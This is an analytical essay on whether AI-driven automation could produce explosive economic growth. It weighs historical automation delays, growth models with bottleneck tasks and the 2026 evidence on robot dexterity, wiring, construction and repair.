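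Lee's more modest example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. They seemed to work very well when he saw them six years earlier, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, reliability and thin profit margins slowed them down, and does not think they lacked any major breakthrough.

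### Waiting for the machine and waiting for it to spread

The cases differ most in where the time went.

| Step | First patent or prototype | Commercial use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving cloth | 1785 | 1810s | 1830s |
| Picking cotton | 1850 | 1948 | 1967 (90% of the US crop) |
| Switching local calls | 1889 | 1919 at AT&T | 1940 (60% of AT&T's system) |
| Guiding cloth through a sewing machine | 1980s | Simple seams only | Not yet |
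| Driving a taxi | 2015 | 2020 | Not yet |

Cotton growers waited 98 years for a picker they could buy, and then adopted it almost completely in 19. AT&T waited 30 years before installing its first switch and needed another 59 to finish. Neither number can stand in for the other in a forecast, because better inventors would have helped the cotton growers far more than AT&T. If somebody had produced a good picker in 1850 and it had spread at the same speed, the whole change would have taken about a sixth of the time. An equally good switch in 1889 would have saved AT&T only about a third. (This is a little unfair to the inventors, because AT&T kept improving its switches after 1919, and better ones made smaller exchanges worth converting.)

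In four of the five industries, the bottleneck moved: from spinning to weaving, from picking to weeding, from local calls to the calls that still needed an operator, and from driving to remote help and the supply of cars. In the fifth, sewing is still the bottleneck. Some step is always the slowest, so this movement alone is not strong evidence for a permanent limit. How much output can grow before the next step limits it is more important. British cotton output grew about eightfold in twenty years while weaving was still done by hand.

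Much of that growth came from hiring, which can continue only while there are people left to hire. AT&T reached that limit because its need for operators rose faster than the number of women it was willing to employ. A very fast-growing AI industry would reach it sooner. If building data centres, power plants and robots took a million workers today and that number doubled every year, it would exceed the US workforce of about 170 million in less than eight years.

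### How far the record applies to AI

These cases are famous partly because they took so long, and steps that were automated quickly rarely get written about. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn and antibiotics, which spread quickly because farmers and doctors could use them without changing much else. A broader sample is less extreme. Heinicke and Grove cite a study by Arnulf Grübler of 265 innovations, which took 41 years on average to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use, with 15 to 30 years the most common range. But that sample is biased in the other direction, because it includes only innovations that spread and leaves out every machine that never worked, including a century of failed cotton pickers. Rosenberg wrote that historical examples prove nothing by themselves.

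The inventors in all these cases were human, and only a few worked on each problem at a time. AI systems could read all 1,800 cotton-picker patents in an afternoon and propose thousands of new designs. That would probably have shortened the 98 years a great deal, but it is hard to know by how much. Cotton ripens once a year, so Campbell's two decades of work gave him only about twenty seasons of tests. To learn faster, an AI would have needed either many machines in the field at once or a very good simulation of a cotton plant, including the leaves and stems that spoiled his results. When experiments are slow, extra intelligence helps mainly by getting more information from each one.

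The incentives to automate stubborn steps are stronger now than they were in cotton or clothing. Planters and clothing companies had cheap labour, so an almost adequate machine was worth little to them. Data centre developers already pay electricians far more than home builders do, and a delay leaves expensive chips idle. By Rosenberg's reasoning, engineers and investors should concentrate on these steps, which makes a wait of a century unlikely. But Roberts started from a spinning machine that already worked with a person guiding it, whereas nobody yet knows how to build a robot that can wire an old building.

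Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, thinks AI may break the historical pattern because it can be general. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with special methods, but AI gained the ability to code, converse and write essays at about the same time, when developers trained models on a very broad range of material. She expects the same pattern in physical work. If she is right, nobody will have to invent a cotton picker, a sewing robot and a robot electrician separately, and the long first wait in the table will happen once instead of once for each trade.

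Lee doubts that this would shorten the second wait as much. He estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from one humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones. That is close to the 19 years the cotton picker needed after its launch, though the picker had to spread through only one crop in one country. Faster factories could beat his estimate, and the next sections discuss how much faster they could be. Industries that have organised their work around people, as AT&T had, might also need time to adapt. Some would have to change basic parts of their systems before they could use a general robot, as AT&T had to change telephone numbers.

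## Whether an economy can grow around a task nobody has automated

Once an economy has no more people to hire for a task that machines can't do, it can keep growing only if it automates the task, uses less of it per unit of output, or didn't need more of it to grow.

### Work that must grow and work that can stay fixed

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work, according to what happens to it as output grows without limit. For bottleneck work, either the amount done or the value of one more unit must also grow without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, deliveries, science, policing and maintaining infrastructure. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed as output grows, and its price stays below some fixed level. He suggests that this kind includes arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer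 support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.

His definition of a bottleneck covers more than weak links. In the earlier formula for design and wiring, a fixed amount of wiring caps output only if σ is below 1. At σ = 2, output can grow without limit even if the amount of wiring stays fixed, but the value of one more metre of wiring also rises without limit, so wiring still counts as bottleneck work. He is separating the tasks that eventually become worth automating, however expensive the machine, from those that don't.

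In his model, the amount of any type of work is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour on it, Q is the computing power (compute) that goes into it, and α is the compute that a machine needs to replace one unit of labour. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every type of work and that total compute grows without limit. He includes physical work, for which Q stands for the computing power and energy that computers use to control machines.

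Machines therefore eventually take on all bottleneck work. People and AI could not keep to separate tasks for ever, the way two trading countries can specialise, because the machines' part would keep expanding while the human part stayed fixed. Extra human work would become more and more valuable relative to extra machine work, and since α is finite, firms would at some point gain by moving compute to the human tasks. People may keep doing supplementary work, because its price may never rise high enough to make automating it worthwhile.

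Even a very inefficient machine would do. Suppose robots could wire buildings today, but at 100 times the electricians' price. With a fixed number of electricians, the price of wiring relative to design rises in proportion to (D/W)^(1/σ), so the robots become worth using once design has grown by a factor of 100^σ:

| σ | Growth in design before the robots pay |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times |
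| 1 | 100 times |
| 2 | 10,000 times |

The more a shortage of wiring holds back everything else, the sooner even a very expensive wiring robot becomes profitable. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) makes the same point about the whole economy. If machines that can do all work can be built, however expensive they are, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

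Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output in Restrepo's model grows at the same rate as compute. With robots as inefficient as these, nearly all the compute and energy would go into wiring, so output would start growing from a low level. The model also doesn't predict when that growth would begin, and it takes the growth of compute as given, although chip factories and power plants need wiring too.

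### If machines need to do only some of the work

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), who discussed Restrepo's work at the conference where he presented it, think he asks more of AI than growth requires (*Discussion*). Compute cannot replace athletes, because people watch sport to see other people compete, but the economy can grow without automating them. Machines only need to be able to do some set of tasks that, when all of them grow without limit, let output grow without limit too. His result then holds under a weaker condition, though this does not help with wiring unless the economy can manage without more of it.

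Trammell and Korinek also raise two problems that automating labour would not solve. One is that scarce materials, such as rare earths, may still limit growth, since neither people nor AI can make more of them. They doubt that this will matter soon. Rare earths occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so extracting them mainly requires energy, and natural resources receive less than 5% of income. If σ between resources and everything else is 1, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that goes to whatever the economy cannot accumulate. Today that is mainly labour, which receives about two thirds of income, so technology that improves by 1% a year gives 1.5% growth. If only resources were left, with a 5% share, the same improvement would give 20% growth. A σ below 1 would eventually produce a hard limit, but the small share of income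 going to resources suggests the limit is some way off.

The other problem is the supply of compute. According to Thompson and colleagues, the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% between 2015 and 2018. They also warned that some abilities might need vastly more compute, and gave the example of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI had scored 16%. Later models have scored far higher on that test, but the warning may still apply to physical work, where progress has been slower.

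Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, asks what happens if at least one essential physical task has an infinite α, so that no amount of compute can replace the people doing it. He assumes that σ between cognitive and physical work is 1. The growth rate of output is then

g(output) = (1 − β) · g(compute) + β · [g(workers) + g(their productivity)]

where β is the weight of physical work. If β is 0.5, compute grows by 20% a year, and physical workers become neither more numerous nor more productive, output still grows by 10% a year. Those workers receive half of all income for ever.

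In this model the economy grows around the task, but only because σ is 1. With the same weights and a σ of 0.5, output could at most double. The extension is therefore more informative about wages than about whether an economy can escape a bottleneck.

The assumption that physical tasks will always require infinite compute is also hard to defend. Human bodies do all these tasks on about 100 watts, so they are physically possible. In another version, Bara assumes that physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work. If compute grows by 22% a year, machines can take over the cognitive work after about 12 years and the physical work after 92. But Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power of all Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months. At that rate, the 92 years would shrink to 22, though nobody knows whether such growth could continue for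 that long.

### Three ways to need fewer electricians

Real firms have options that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out. They can aim research at the task that is holding them back, replace a procedure with another that needs less of the task, or sell something different. All three can be tried on the wiring of a data centre. Suppose that one data centre takes a million hours of electricians' time. (The savings below are invented, to show how they combine.)

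Coey expects firms to aim research at the bottleneck, and AI could do much of that research. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones. Suppose the virtual researchers develop a robot that pulls cable through open trays, which is 60% of the electricians' work. People would still have to connect and test everything, which is the remaining 400,000 hours of work.

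Robots also need data about the task, and *Data-Driven Automation* gives a reason to expect markets to produce it. In the paper, machines learn from whatever the economy produces. If tasks are complements, firms cannot put all their capital into the tasks with plenty of data. They must also carry out the tasks with little data, and the data they collect by doing so eventually lets machines take over even the long tail of tasks. However, firms put too little capital into the data-poor tasks because they ignore the value that their data will have for others. The incentive that Coey describes therefore exists but may be weaker than it should be.

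A different procedure can help even without better robots. If a factory assembles the wiring into modules with plugs, electricians on the site have fewer connections to make. Suppose this halves the remaining work to 200,000 hours. Some work moves to the factory, where it is repetitive and much easier to automate. The modules would have to be reliable, since a hidden fault in one could waste more time than the plugs saved.

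Demand can also shift away from the task that nobody has automated. Data centre customers want computing and do not care how many buildings it takes. If better chips deliver 50% more computing per building, the same computing needs a third less wiring, or about 133,000 hours. But demand can also shift towards work that is hard to automate. Thompson and colleagues point out that people spend more on healthcare, entertainment and education as they get richer, and much of that work is hard to automate. Cheaper computing may also lead customers to buy more of it.

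Together, these changes let the same electricians build 7.5 times as much computing. An industry that doubled every year would use up that gain in less than three years, and it would need savings on this scale again and again to keep growing.

### When research pays for more research

Whether the savings can keep coming depends on how strongly better technology speeds up the research behind it. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. If AI does the research, better technology also raises research effort, by making the economy richer and letting it build more machines. Growth becomes explosive, in the sense that its rate keeps rising, if

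r / (1 − a) > 1

where a is the percentage by which 1% more capital raises output. The division by 1 − a captures the economic part of the loop: better technology raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. If the result is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a value of 0.32 for r, the returns to research effort in the US economy, taken from earlier work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Growth accelerates if r/(1 − a) is greater than 1, where a is the share of output that comes from inputs the economy can accumulate, such as machines. Today a is about a third, which makes the ratio only 0.48, so automating research alone would not be enough. The ratio passes 1 when a exceeds 0.68. If machines did all the work and only natural resources were fixed, a would be about 0.95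 and the ratio would be 6.4.

These figures treat technology as a single thing, but Coey suggested tracking different kinds of ideas separately. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) does this. In its model, progress in one research sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

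A simplified example with two sectors, software and chips, shows how they can produce an explosion together when neither would alone. AI researchers run on both, so improving either one raises the effective number of researchers. Suppose that 1% more research effort makes software 0.8% better. Software progress alone would then fade out, because each round of improvement is only 0.8 times the size of the last. For chips, Trammell and Korinek put r, the percentage improvement from 1% more research effort, at about 5, if chip research has not benefited from progress in other industries. Suppose AI does so little of that research that 1% more AI labour raises the effort by only 0.05%. This still makes chips 0.25% better. The total is 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05, which is enough for an explosion because it is above 1.

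In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. The model stops being usable at that point, as Jones and Tonetti's fast case does when income becomes infinite. The 5% seems easy to reach, because much of the research on chips and robots already happens at a computer.

Weak links make it much harder to keep such a loop going. If σ between research tasks is 0.5, unlimited AI labour on 5% of them raises research output by only about 11%, even if the researchers it frees all move to the other 95%. After that, more AI labour adds nothing until AI can do more of the tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. That condition is hard to meet in physical research, because the remaining tasks would include building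 prototypes and running experiments.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about AI research. A shortage of people, compute or data can break the self-improvement loop. Higher output can pay for more compute and data, but it increases the supply of people much more slowly.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, how much of that work it does with a given amount of compute. In simple models, enough efficiency can make up for limited capability. The paper's author objects that these models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers. The objection is at least as strong for physical work, because robots that can only pack boxes cannot wire a building,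 however many there are.

### How exact the numbers have to be

Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), objects that predictions of explosive growth depend on the exact value of one parameter. In the simplest model of full automation, without better technology, output is proportional to capital raised to the power *a*. If *a* is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If *a* is slightly below 1, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly above 1, output becomes infinite in finite time. No economist can measure *a* precisely enough to tell which would happen.

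Erdil and Besiroglu avoid the knife edge by including research, which lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.68. Hammond disagrees because he expects the return to research to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply. He also cites the finding by Bloom and colleagues that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, but the 0.32 reduction in the threshold comes from the same work and already reflects that decline. Hammond's prediction goes further, and if it is right, the threshold would move back towards 1.

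Even then, the knife edge matters less for the next few decades than for the very long run. Suppose research stops helping altogether and a is 0.95. If capital at first grows by 30% a year, it would still be growing by 27% a year after increasing tenfold, and by 21% after increasing a thousandfold. Growth eventually fades, but the world has changed enormously by then. The objection is stronger when machines do only part of the work, because a is then lower and growth fades much sooner.

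Hammond also doubts that people could consume so much. Even if a pizzeria gets more efficient as it grows, its customers will eventually tire of pizza, and its methods may not help anyone make hamburgers. This is a serious problem for GDP forecasts, because GDP depends on what people want to buy. It matters less for Karnofsky's narrower claim, since companies or governments may want more power plants and robots long after consumers have enough of everything.

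Restrepo uses baristas in Washington as an example of what he calls supplementary work. Machines can already make coffee, but people with high incomes still pay other people to serve it. A large share of spending going to human labour therefore does not prove that the labour is a bottleneck, because some of the money may pay for work that customers prefer people to do.

### Delays that money cannot shorten

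In 2023 the economist Matt Clancy debated these questions in *The Great Inflection?* with Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the 2023 review. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the usual rate for a decade or more. If AI could do most human tasks, Besiroglu thought the probability of explosive growth was 65%, while Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down. Crops need time to grow, and diseases need time to progress before a trial can show whether a drug works. A robot may have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because the work doesn't produce data any faster. Builders need planning permission, new drugs need approval, and plumbers need licences. He does not think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but thinks that together they probably would.

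Besiroglu replies that a richer economy could run many experiments at once. Instead of launching one rocket, studying the explosion and trying again a year later, engineers could launch hundreds of designs together. AI could also design more informative experiments and replace some of them with simulations. Clancy calls these replies speculative, and how well the first one works depends on what the experiments are for. Suppose that each test takes a year and that engineers can run about 1,000 at a time:

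| Purpose of the tests | One at a time | 1,000 at once |
|---|---|---|
| Try 1,000 unrelated materials | 1,000 years | 1 year |
| Find the best of 1,000 settings, where each result rules out half of those left | 10 years | 1 year |
| See whether a cable lasts 10 years in use | 10 years | 10 years |

In the second row, a thousand times as many tests make the search only ten times faster, because someone who tests one setting at a time can use each result to choose the next. In the third, they make no difference. (Engineers do heat cables to age them faster, but they then have to know that heat causes the same damage as time.)

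Trammell and Korinek describe the extreme case, in which some research must happen in sequence and technology cannot advance faster than a fixed maximum rate, however many researchers work on it. Automating research would then raise growth only to that maximum. Nobody knows how high the maximum is, but better technology would probably raise it, since computer simulation has already replaced some physical testing.

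Approvals are different, because governments can shorten them. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, since countries that allowed AI would gain so much. They cite England, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s but failed to stop either. But that example shows only that it is hard to keep a technology from spreading abroad. Nuclear power, which they also discuss, shows that a country's rules can hold back a valuable technology within its borders for decades.

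A fixed delay also differs from a fixed number of permits. If approval for a factory takes two years, a company can apply for a hundred factories at once, though it must predict demand two years earlier. If an office has enough staff to approve only ten factories a year, the company must wait, unless AI can do the office's work or the government hires more people.

Historical evidence supports Clancy in one respect. Rising wages have always given firms a reason to automate whatever was still expensive, and research spending grew through the 20th century, yet US growth stayed at about 2%. Besiroglu replies that general AI would automate many tasks at once, an argument McCluskey and Cotra also make about robots. Past growth figures cannot settle whether AI will do so.

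### How fast the human share has to shrink

Clancy attributes steady growth to two forces that cancel out. In his example, machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, so there are 1% more people for each remaining task. But new ideas also get 1% harder to find, so progress continues at the same rate. Growth accelerates only if automation gets faster or reaches every task.

Erdil and Besiroglu show how much partial automation could add. Suppose that AI supplies unlimited work on most tasks, people keep a share f, and everyone whose task disappears moves to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of f^(−1/(1−σ)):

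| Tasks people keep | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 27 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 72 times | 400 times |

These gains are far larger than those in the earlier table for infinitely productive machines, which gave 3.6 times with 5% of the work left and a σ of 0.3. The figure here for the same case is 20 times as large, entirely because everyone moves into the remaining twentieth of the tasks. Nearly all the benefit therefore depends on accountants and drivers becoming electricians and nurses, and doing the work as well as the people already in those jobs.

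The review's example of a 100-fold gain used a σ of 0.5. Erdil and Besiroglu thought values below about a third, which would prevent very large increases in output, were probably implausible. Jones and Tonetti's main case now uses 0.3. With 10% of tasks still not automated, this lowers the gain from 100-fold to 27-fold, which still allows growth of 30% a year if the change takes less than about 12 years.

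In 2023, the review treated research by AI as a future possibility, but AI companies now report that AI speeds up their own research, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. That makes the software half of the argument much stronger. However, the review also named general-purpose robotics as a reason automation might be slow, and that question is still open. It judged that the slowest plausible transition would take about 30 to 40 years, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even".

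The same formula gives the speed that an explosion would need. If machines take over a fraction d of the remaining human tasks each year, and the number of workers stays fixed, the ceiling on output rises each year by a factor of (1 − d)^(−1/(1−σ)). At a σ of 0.3:

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Yearly growth of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (US private business since 1950) | about 2.5% |
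| 4% (the computer industry) | 6% |
| 17% | 30% |

Growth of 30% a year would therefore require automation about ten times as fast as in the past, and four times as fast as in the computer industry. If automation is slower than that, the tasks not yet automated take up a growing share of costs and keep growth below 30%, however good the software becomes.

Output could grow explosively even if some tasks were never automated, but those tasks would eventually end the rapid growth. If machines took over 17% of the remaining human tasks each year, the human share would fall from the 19% that ChatGPT estimated for 2023 to 3% within a decade, and output could grow about fourteenfold. Rapid growth would stop there if nobody ever automated the last 3%.

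## Which physical steps machines still cannot do

While people still do some of the work, how far industry can grow depends on which tasks that growth requires and which of those tasks machines still cannot do.

### The work in an industry that only copies itself

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses input–output tables to find out what such an industry needs. In these tables, the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, covers its electricity and ore, and the entry for aircraft covers the aluminium. The latest full tables describe 402 industries in 2017. Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, replaces the human labour in each industry with robots and computer chips, then works out what the economy would produce if it used its output only to build more of itself.

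Most of what people buy disappears from such an economy. Robots don't eat in restaurants or go to school, so waiters, teachers, doctors and care workers drop out. So do researchers, because Binder assumes that the designs already exist. That leaves mainly construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers, with the materials and energy they require. (The consumer economy drops out completely only once the industry employs nobody. Until then, someone has to feed and house its workers.)

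Binder then breaks the remaining occupations into activities, using the O\*NET database, and weights each activity by the number of people who perform it. Only a third of the work turns out to need hands:

| Kind of work | Share | What Binder expects to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible from a computer | about 53% | Software, mostly for paperwork, data collection and coordination |
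| Operating cars, cranes and other machines | 6% | Sensors and AI control on the same machines |
| Reading instruments, measuring, inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones that carry them |
| Manual work in factories | about 16.5% | Robot arms and simple grippers |
| Manual work outdoors | about 10.5% | Construction machines with arms |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | about 6% | Roughly human-shaped robots |

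A small share of the work can still be a bottleneck. Suppose that machines can do everything except installation and repair, which must grow in step with output. Without retraining, output could hardly grow. If every other worker retrained as an installer or repairer, output could grow about 17-fold before the industry ran out of people. Binder makes the same calculation for one task in 20 and gets 20-fold growth.

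Several judgements behind the table are untested. Binder sorted the activities himself, and the number of people who perform an activity may be a poor guide to the hours it takes. He did not grade construction tasks one by one, which he says a rigorous answer would require. For installation and repair, he relies largely on videos of humanoid robots doing light housework, often under remote control, and none of the videos shows a robot digging or using a power tool. His estimate that today's machines could do all but a few percent of tasks is a guess, and it assumes AI that can already do any job a person can do remotely.

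### What robots could do in 2026

Humanoid robots are now in mass production. Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, and DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's total for the first nine months passed 38,000. Other counts are much higher. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry group that put China's shipments alone at over 40,000 in the first half of the year.

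Few of these robots do industrial work. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and data collection, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. Factories and warehouses worldwide therefore received about 4,000 robots. Growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, theme parks and public places, according to DIGITIMES.

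The robots that already earn their keep without a human controller are mostly simpler machines. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence task by task in February, and some of the results may have improved since:

| Task | Success rate | Speed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | Over 99% | Close to a person's | Commercial use |
| Folding napkins | 99.4% | About 60% of a person's | Commercial use |
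| Plugging connectors on flexible cables into battery packs | 99% (company's claim) | Equal to a person's (company's claim) | In use at the battery maker CATL |
| Plugging in rigid connectors, such as USB sticks | 100% | 27 seconds each | Laboratory |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | 95% | A quarter of a person's | One-hour demonstration |
| Threading shoelaces through eyelets | 83% | A fifth of a person's | Laboratory |
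| Folding jeans | 75% | A tenth of a person's, at most | Laboratory |
| Connecting the cables inside a PC case | Nobody has tried the whole task | Unknown | Laboratory, parts only |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Nobody has shown the whole task | Unknown | Early research |

Robots do best where the surroundings stay the same or small errors do no harm. Mining companies already run thousands of driverless trucks, because a truck can be ten centimetres off its line without consequence. A gripper with the same error would fail to pick up a glass. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is getting robots to cope with objects and places that were not in the training data, which is called transfer. Most demonstrations do not test it. Rivière and Denain are less concerned about speed, since a slow robot can work 20 hours a day.

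There is little public data on how long robots run between failures. In the best case that Rivière and Denain found, a robot from the company Dyna folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human help. That is about one napkin every 100 seconds, so the claim that it worked at 60% of human speed seems generous. Dyna's robot later folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, and 99% of them passed inspection. These runs are impressive, but the robot was repeating nearly the same task each time.

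### Bodies or control software

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether "bad bodies" or "bad brains" hold humanoid robots back. Cotra suspects the control software is the problem, while Lee thinks the bodies also fall well short in their hands and durability.

The benchmark *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, May 2026) allows a rough comparison of the two. A robot arm with a two-finger gripper moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. In some runs, a person steered the arm remotely. In others, one of four publicly available AI models controlled it after training on about 13 hours of demonstrations.

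| Who does the work | Average time per item |
|---|---|
| A person at normal pace (presumably by hand) | about 2.7 seconds |
| A person steering the robot arm | 10.5 seconds |
| The best AI model steering the same arm | about 77 seconds |

A person takes about four times as long to do the task through the arm as by hand, and AI controlling the arm takes seven times as long as that. Software therefore slows this task more than hardware does. The factor of four probably overstates the delay caused by the arm itself, because it includes the awkwardness of remote control, which AI would not necessarily share.

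The comparison also has limits on the software side. Arkhangelskiy counts an item that the robot loses as 240 seconds, so the AI's average mixes slowness with failure. He also used each model's standard training recipe, which a company would try to improve. The operator had to make a safety stop in about 4% of the runs with the two best models and 19% with the worst. In results from April, the best model on the benchmark needed human help about every four minutes. Moving things between bins also suits a two-finger gripper, so the robot's body might hold it back much more in a job such as tightening a hidden nut.

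Speed has a large effect on cost. Unitree's child-sized G1 humanoid sells for about $13,500, while Figure's full-size robot costs $130,000, according to Rivière and Denain. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked as fast as the $30-an-hour worker it replaced. At the speed of the best model in PhAIL, it would take more than three years, even if it needed no repairs or supervision.

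Lee's doubts about durability are harder to check. He describes a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. Suppose each robot replaces one full-time worker but needs eight hours of a technician's time every week. One technician could then keep only five robots running, so a robot workforce would still need a fifth as many people as before. Better control software would not remove that limit unless robots could repair one another.

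Weak software also makes the hardware's limits hard to find. Binder points out that there has been little reason to build a strong, general-purpose body that no software could control. Existing bodies can therefore do at least what remote-controlled demonstrations show, and better bodies may be fairly easy to build. For light handling, the evidence favours Cotra and Binder. Hardly anyone has published a comparable test for heavy work or work that depends on touch.

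### Hands and touch

The roboticist Brooks makes the most detailed case against today's robot hands in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, arguing that human dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a test at Umeå University, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

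Companies such as Tesla and Figure plan to train their robots largely on video of people at work, which contains no record of touch. Brooks doubts that more video will make up for this. Machine learning succeeded with speech and images, he argues, partly because engineers already knew how to record them in a form that preserved what people need to hear or see. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch. He expects it to take more than ten years before anyone profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity. (His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why it doesn't build humanoids.)

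More sensors alone may not solve the problem. Sharpa makes a robot hand with over 1,000 touch sensors in each fingertip, about as many as Brooks counts in a person's, yet the company admits that general-purpose dexterity remains limited, according to Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?*. That fits Brooks's argument about data, since a robot must also learn what the signals mean.

Binder replies that most work does not need a hand as good as a person's. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. Binder adds that people with numbed fingertips can still pick up a brimming glass without spilling it, and that people with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by eye.

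This is good evidence about bodies but weaker evidence about robots, because a human brain controls the hook or manipulator. Many people who use a hook also have one natural hand to help it. Binder also found few examples of tools or forceful work in the recordings that companies use to train robots.

Brooks and Binder disagree less than they seem to. When a reader pointed out that a woman born without a sense of touch has a job, Brooks answered that she could not do every manual job at normal speed, and that people without arms cannot do factory jobs unless someone restructures the jobs. Brooks disputes the claim that humanoids can step into existing jobs without such changes, while Binder expects industry to make those changes.

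How much touch matters depends on the job. If lacking it only slows a machine down, longer hours can make up for the lost speed. A machine working at a quarter of a person's speed for all 168 hours of the week does slightly more than a person who works 40. But extra time may not help when touch is the only source of information, as when someone feels for a connector behind a panel.

### Cables, building sites and breakdowns

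A wiring harness is the bundle of cables that connects the parts of a car or other machine. Machines can cut, strip, crimp, splice and tape the wires, but none can lay out a whole harness. The cables are as floppy as cloth, nearly every harness is different, and wages are low enough that specialised machines have struggled to compete. Laboratory robots are only beginning to guide single wires into clamps. Binder treats harness assembly as the one real exception to his optimism about factory work.

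Robots already fold towels commercially, so softness alone does not explain the difficulty. A folded towel is acceptable if its edges are a centimetre or two out of line, but a plug has to line up with its socket. CATL's robots appear to plug in flexible cables successfully, which is progress, but they need to control only the end of a cable and insert it into a familiar battery pack. Laying out a harness requires controlling the whole length of many cables at once.

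Outdoor work is less delicate but less predictable. Excavators, concrete pumps and cranes already move most of the heavy material on building sites. People still lay and join buried pipes, tie steel reinforcing bars, and catch hanging beams to line them up and bolt them. Binder thinks ordinary engineering could produce machines for these jobs, such as a boom lift with robot arms in place of the workers' basket. He may be right, since the parts are large and the machine supplies the force, but nobody has built a general machine like this. According to Rivière and Denain, construction robots mostly handle single steps, such as bricklaying or surveying.

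Some outdoor jobs are also widely scattered. In the debate with Cotra, Lee mentions people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables or move through crawl spaces to connect them. Even if machines did 99% of the work at every mine and along every cable, someone would have to be nearby for the other 1%. One person cannot cover a mine in Chile and a telephone pole in Ohio, so the number of people needed would fall more slowly than the amount of human work.

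Repair combines most of these difficulties. Breakdowns are irregular, and the broken part is surrounded by whatever else people have built there. Binder argues that much of the challenge is finding the fault, which capable AI could do. The robot must then reach the fault and apply enough force. A person braced against something solid can push about three times as hard as one standing free, and a robot could clamp itself in place to get the same benefit. Binder is least confident about work the robot can't see, such as loosening fasteners inside a cabinet, because current grippers have little sense of touch.

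### Changing the step so that no hand is needed

Industry often automates a manual step by redesigning it so that it no longer requires hands. Brooks describes how retailers have switched to soft packaging partly because robots with suction cups can grab it easily. A factory can bolt a welding torch or drill to a robot arm so the arm doesn't have to grip a handle. A machine can squeeze out a line of sealant instead of peeling and sticking on a rubber seal as a worker would.

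The same approach works for installation and repair. Besides wiring modules, builders can order an entire data-centre power room that arrives tested and ready to connect. Equipment makers can add guide pins that pull a module into position and plugs that a machine can join, so nobody has to align the parts by feel. When something breaks, a robot can swap the whole module, and another machine can repair it on a bench or scrap it. Airlines and data centres already handle many repairs this way. Lee, who is otherwise sceptical, accepts that if the world's machines had bigger knobs, cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks.

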